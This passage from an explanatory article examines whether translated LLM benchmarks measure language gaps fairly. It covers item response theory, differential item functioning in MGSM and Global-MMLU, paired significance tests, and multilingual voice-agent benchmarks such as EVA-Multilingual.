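The premises also don't have to hold exactly. Suppose a model scores 90% in English and 78% in Swahili. Reviewers find that the share of defective items is 5 percentage points higher in Swahili, which could lower the model's score by about 3 points if it only guesses on those items. The scorer lowers it by another point, and a different register would raise it by 2. Even if all these errors lower the Swahili score, they explain only about 6 of the 12 points. The conclusion still holds if the other 6 are more than chance would produce.

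Training on the English items can also create a gap, and all six checks may miss this cause. Testing the model on items written after its training would show whether the gap persists.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People use the same results table to rank models in Thai, to say that a model does worse in Thai than in English, and to say that the gap between the two languages is larger for one model than for another.

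Ranking the models needs the least evidence, because they all take the same test with the same faults. The ranking is fairly reliable unless those faults lower some models' scores more than others'. This fits the earlier findings that translation errors hardly changed the predicted rankings, and that translated MMLU ranked models much as several native tests did.

Comparing one model's Thai and English scores requires all six premises and the same items in both languages. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of the language models inside voice agents, has different agents and tasks in each language. Every model except OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored highest in English, and one scored 30 points lower in Marathi. *MTVA-Bench* does not attribute these differences to language, since the Marathi tasks may have been harder.

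Faults often don't cancel out when researchers compare the size of two models' gaps. By the defective-item formula, the same faulty items create a larger false gap for a strong model than for a weak one. A scorer can cause a similar problem. The number formats that lowered GPT-5's French score on MGSM did not lower DeepSeek V3's, so comparing their French gaps would have partly measured how they write numbers.

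Which model has the larger gap between languages can also depend on how the gap is measured. Suppose one model scores 98% in English and 94% in another language, while a second scores 60% and 52%. The second has the larger gap in percentage points, but the first makes three times as many errors in the other language as in English, and the second only 1.2 times as many. Researchers who compare gaps should therefore state which measure they use.

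A developer who wants to know what to improve needs even more detail. Wei (2026), in *Beyond Scores and Rankings*, studied ways to shorten multilingual benchmarks and found that the methods that best preserved model rankings were not always best at identifying each model's weak skills.

### Measurement invariance and item difficulty

Two versions of a test are comparable if they have what psychologists call measurement invariance. This condition holds if test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of answering an item correctly, whichever version they take.

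Item response theory (IRT) offers a way to test this. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how able each test-taker is and how hard each item is. The simplest version, the one-parameter model, is

P(correct) = σ(θ − *b*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − *b*)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and σ is the logistic function. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, measured in units called logits. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With an ability 1 logit higher, its chance is 73%, and with an ability 2 logits higher, it is 88%.

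An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder in one language than in another for models of equal ability. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 in English and 1 in Hindi. A model with an ability of 1 in both languages has a 73% chance of answering correctly in English and a 50% chance in Hindi.

Differential item functioning (DIF) appears when particular items become harder or easier relative to the others, as they would if a translator turned "5 less" into "5 times less". With a language gap, a model that is weaker in Hindi will fail more Hindi items, but the items that were hardest in English should still be the hardest.

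The two-parameter version of IRT multiplies (θ − *b*) by the item's discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. The three-parameter version also includes the chance that a very weak model gets the item right by guessing.

### How item difficulty changes in translation

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard applied these models to two translated benchmarks in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (November 2026). They tested openly available language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, 102 of them on MGSM in 11 languages and 103 on a 400-item version of Global-MMLU in seven.

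They first tested whether the items kept the same order of difficulty in every language, using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if the rankings are identical. On MGSM, *W* was 0.54, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.50 between two languages. Among the pairs they highlight, German and Russian agreed best, with a correlation of 0.72, while French and Telugu had a correlation of 0.19.

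Discrimination was much less stable, with a *W* of about 0.18. Unrelated rankings in 11 languages would give about 0.09, so an item that separates strong models from weak ones in English may not do so in Japanese. Noisy estimates explain only part of this. When Dhar and colleagues estimated discrimination separately from two halves of the models, the two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.6 within a language, compared with 0.1 between languages.

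They then tested individual items for DIF:

1. They chose as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. For MGSM, this was 63 of the 250 items.
2. They adjusted each language's difficulty scale so that the anchors matched their English versions.
3. They compared the difficulty of every other item with its difficulty in English, and flagged differences too large to be due to chance. A correction for testing many items kept the expected share of false flags at 5%.

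| Benchmark | Average share of tested items flagged | Range between languages | Average shift in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34.2% to 63.1% | 1.14 logits |
| Global-MMLU | 31.8% | 21.0% to 69.1% | 1.50 logits |

A shift of 1.14 logits is large. If an item becomes that much harder, a model with a 50% chance of answering it correctly in English has a 24% chance in the other language. Swahili had the highest share of flagged items on Global-MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. Without Swahili, the average share of flagged items on Global-MMLU would be 24.3%.

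These figures don't show that half of MGSM is mistranslated. The average shift includes both items that became easier and items that became harder, and the two can partly cancel out in a model's total score. Many of the tested models also come from the same families. If related models make the same mistakes, the sample effectively contains fewer than 100 independent models, and the statistical test will flag too many items.

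The one-parameter model could also flag items wrongly, because it assumes that every item separates strong and weak models equally sharply. Models' abilities fall in a lower range in Swahili than in English, so an item that separates them unusually sharply or weakly can appear to have changed in difficulty.

Dhar and colleagues describe science items as more stable across languages, and difficulty rankings did agree better for science and medicine than for other subjects (a *W* of 0.65 against 0.56). But the DIF test flagged 45.1% of items in science, technology, engineering and maths, the highest share of any subject area, and only 23.5% in the humanities. A benchmark builder would therefore reach different conclusions about which subjects translate safely, depending on which measure they used.

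Some of the DIF on MGSM probably comes from known faults, because Dhar and colleagues cite the original benchmark, not the corrected MGSM-Rev2. Repeating the test on the corrected items would show how many flags disappear. Repeating it with stronger models would also help, since they may handle badly worded items better.

Model rankings were much more consistent across languages than individual items were. Dhar and colleagues used results in one language to choose the half of the items that were most informative under the one-parameter model, then ranked other language models on those items in a second language. The correlation with the ranking on the full test was typically 0.95 for MGSM and 0.88 for Global-MMLU. A benchmark can therefore rank models well in Swahili even if many of its items are harder or easier than in English.

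### A fault that makes every item harder

Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability lies in particular items and is not inherent to a language, so retranslating or removing those items could fix it. Their results support the first half of that conclusion, but the method can't rule out a fault that affects the whole test.

Suppose a model has an ability of 2 in English and an item has a difficulty of 0, so the model has an 88% chance of answering correctly. In Hindi, its chance on the same item is 73%. There are two possible explanations:

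- The model's ability is still 2, but every Hindi item is 1 logit harder.
- The items are as hard as in English, but the model's ability in Hindi is 1.

In both cases θ − *b* is 1. The formula contains only that difference, so the two explanations predict the same answers to every item, and no amount of data from the test can distinguish them.

The researcher assumes that the anchor items are equally hard in both languages and adjusts the scale to fit. If every item, including the anchors, is 1 logit harder in Hindi, this adjustment removes the extra difficulty from the item estimates. No item then shows differential item functioning (DIF), and the model appears less able in Hindi.

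A clean DIF test is no evidence against faults that affect nearly every item, and several of the faults described earlier could do so. A scorer may look for the word "Answer" in one language when the model writes its final line in another, a translation program may produce stiff text throughout, or a builder may choose a register that is rarely written, such as formal Javanese.

Researchers need evidence from outside the test to find problems that shift the whole score in one language. They can change the scorer or the register and see whether the whole score moves, or have another team translate the items independently. They can also give both versions to bilingual people who have studied the subject in both languages. If a model scores lower in Hindi and these people do too, the Hindi version is probably harder, though some of them may still be less used to taking exams in Hindi.

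### DIF in translated tests for people

Translation can also change how difficult a test question is for people. *Identifying the Causes of DIF in Translated Verbal Items* (Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci, 1999) compared Hebrew questions from Israel's university entrance test with their Russian translations. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people of equal ability in different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. The study found DIF in 34% of the items. Analogies had the highest rate, at 65%, and most of those favoured the Russian speakers, so translation had often made them easier. The causes included changes in word difficulty, changes in item format and differences in cultural relevance.

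The 34% is close to the 31.8% for Global-MMLU, but the match means little because the share of flagged items depends on the number of test-takers and the statistical threshold as well as on the translation. Comparing the causes is more useful, because all of them also occur in AI benchmarks. For example, translating "American multiplication table" word for word into Spanish changes the difficulty of the question.

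Most people take only one language version of a test, so researchers have to match Hebrew speakers with Russian speakers of similar ability. A model can be given both versions without fatigue affecting its answers, and nothing carries over from the first if they are run in separate sessions. That makes it easy to compare results item by item. But if a fault affects every item in one version, the comparison can't separate its effect from a real difference in the model's ability between the two languages.

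In human testing, researchers also examine flagged items to find out why they were flagged. Gierl, Rogers and Klinger (1999), in *Using Statistical and Judgmental Reviews*, compared English and French versions of a Canadian sixth-grade achievement test in maths and social studies. They flagged items with three statistical methods and then reviewed those items for causes. Dhar and colleagues report no such review, so it isn't clear how many of their flagged items contain translation errors, use unfamiliar content, or are harmless.

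The next step is to revise the items that show differential item functioning (DIF). Allalouf (2018) writes that translating a test generally doesn't produce two psychometrically equivalent tests, but that revising these items makes equivalence more likely. AI benchmark builders could do the same, as long as they also revise items that became easier in translation.

### A paired test of a small gap

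Even a perfect translation leaves the question of chance. Suppose that a model answers 250 items in English and in French, with these results:

| | Right in French | Wrong in French |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 214 | 12 |
| Wrong in English | 9 | 15 |

The model scores 90.4% in English and 89.2% in French, a gap of 1.2 points. It answers 214 items correctly in both languages and fails 15 in both, so those items don't affect the gap. The gap comes from the other 21 items, of which the model answers 12 correctly only in English and 9 only in French.

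If the model is equally able in both languages, each of these 21 items is as likely to favour one language as the other, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 9, in either direction, is

*p* = 2 × [C(21, 12) + C(21, 13) + … + C(21, 21)] / 2²¹ ≈ 0.66,

where C(21, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of 21. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. A gap of this size would appear about two times in three without any difference in ability. With 21 such items, the split would have to reach 16 to 5, a gap of 4.4 points, for *p* to fall below 0.05.

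A *p*-value of 0.66 doesn't show that the model is equally good in both languages. The standard error of the gap is about 1.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2.4 to 4.8 points, and the model could be nearly 5 points worse in French. With the same rate of disagreement, a test of about 800 items would narrow the margin of error from 3.6 points to 2.

As in the register comparison, pairing makes the estimate more precise and identifies the 21 items that a native speaker should read first. Han and colleagues recommend looking at accuracy together with consistency (how often the model's results match across languages) to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it but fails to use it in another language.

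Different patterns of failures can produce the same gap. GPT-5's remaining French gap on the corrected MGSM is also three items in 250, but it failed only one item in English and four in French. If the item it failed in English is among the four it failed in French, *p* is 0.25; otherwise, it is 0.38.

Many models answer differently when asked the same question twice, so some answers would differ between runs even without a second language. Running the English items a second time shows how many. If about 20 items change between two English runs, the 21 that differ between English and French are not evidence that language affects the answers.

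Slator's *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation* reports a warning from researchers at Cohere and Google that many multilingual tests have fewer than 500 prompts per language and that their results rarely include significance tests. Researchers who run significance tests on many languages should also correct for the number of tests, because among 20 languages with no real gap, one would be expected to reach *p* < 0.05 by chance.

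### Voice agents in nine languages

EVA-Multilingual relies on most of these premises. Bogavelli (2026) introduced it for the software company ServiceNow on December 2, 2026, in *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual*. It tests voice agents, which talk to callers and use software tools to carry out their requests. A simulated caller phones the agent to change a flight, for example, or to regain access to an account. Each of the 213 scenarios comes in nine languages.

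According to Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026), a summary of the results, all six systems did worse outside English. Their accuracy fell by 17 points on average, and their conversation-quality score by 11. Accuracy fell by an average of 35 points in Japanese, 26 in Korean and only 6 in German.

Chance can't explain these results. Of 384 differences from English, 153 were significantly negative, whereas about 10 would be at the usual 5% threshold if there were no real differences.

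ServiceNow also prepared its answer keys carefully, at least in English. In *EVA-Bench Data 2.0* (June 2026), the key for each scenario is the state the company's database should be in after the call, and each scenario allows only one correct outcome. People reviewed the scenarios in several rounds, and three leading models then attempted them as text. Whenever a model scored zero, a reviewer checked whether the scenario was at fault. Each remaining scenario was solvable by at least one model.

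Those checks came while ServiceNow was still preparing the other languages, so they are weak evidence on whether the translated scenarios have the same meaning or can still be solved. Giving models the Japanese scenarios as text would be a useful next step. If the models do as well as in English, the 35-point loss comes from the speech part of the task. If they fail, a native speaker should check the translations and the database.

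The database may make the scores less comparable. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing IDs, Voice Languages, and Agent Safety Rails* (2026) reports that agents failed to find records when a caller's name was in the local script and the record was in Latin letters. Agents also confused "Q" and "9", which sound the same in Japanese. A human agent could mishear a code containing either one, and a Japanese company might avoid such codes. Items with these codes may therefore be harder in Japanese for any listener, which would be differential item functioning (DIF) rather than a weakness of the agents.

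ServiceNow only partly adapted the content. In its example, an English-speaking caller named Marcus Chen becomes Éric Nicolas, with a French phone number and email address. But the tasks and business rules stayed the same, and ServiceNow based the 83 healthcare scenarios on American rules, such as the law on family and medical leave. The American rules matter less here than they would in an exam, because the agent works from instructions and doesn't have to recall the law. Separate scores for the airline, IT and healthcare scenarios would show whether those rules affect the gap between the two languages.

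The scorer premise is strongest where a program compares databases, since the comparison is the same in every language once the records match. Other parts of the evaluation use LLM judges. In June, ServiceNow said it was updating its metrics and judges for the new languages, but it gave no figures for how well they agree with native listeners. The simulated caller needs a similar check. If its synthetic voice is less clear in Korean than in German, agents will do worse in Korean even if they handle both languages equally well. Native listeners could write down the names and codes they hear in each language, and the researchers could compare the error rates.

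AI in Testing Daily reports that agents sometimes used the wrong level of formality, which is a real failure and should lower the conversation score. Native speakers would have to judge separately whether the simulated callers speak as Japanese or Korean customers would.

In Japanese, Google's Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, at its low setting, scored 0.50 for accuracy, ahead of Cartesia's agent at 0.32 and ElevenAgents at 0.26. All three ran the same Japanese scenarios, and Gemini's lead is too large to be due to chance, so this is fairly good evidence that it is the best of the three at this task in Japanese. Cartesia scored 0.86 in English and ElevenAgents 0.79, so a buyer who relied on English scores could choose the wrong system for Japanese.

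Le Fil IA reports that Cartesia's agent succeeded in all nine languages on only 7% of scenarios, and that no system exceeded 12%. These low rates don't necessarily indicate a gap between languages. An agent that succeeded 75% of the time in every language would succeed in all nine on only 7.5% of scenarios if its failures were independent (0.75⁹).

*τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva et al., 2026), a similar benchmark with more language checks, found smaller losses. It used native-speaker review and validated judges for 4,500 calls in six languages. Task completion in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi was within 3.2 points of English, but it was 8.4 points lower in Mandarin and 14.7 points lower in Korean. The agents and tasks differ from EVA-Multilingual's, so the better checks may not be the reason for the smaller Korean gap. But since both benchmarks found a large gap in Korean, some of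 it is probably real.

The 35-point loss is a relevant warning for a company that plans to use its existing English codes and Latin-letter records with Japanese callers. Even if the test caused part of the loss, those callers would have the same problems. The loss is much weaker evidence about how well the agents understand Japanese.
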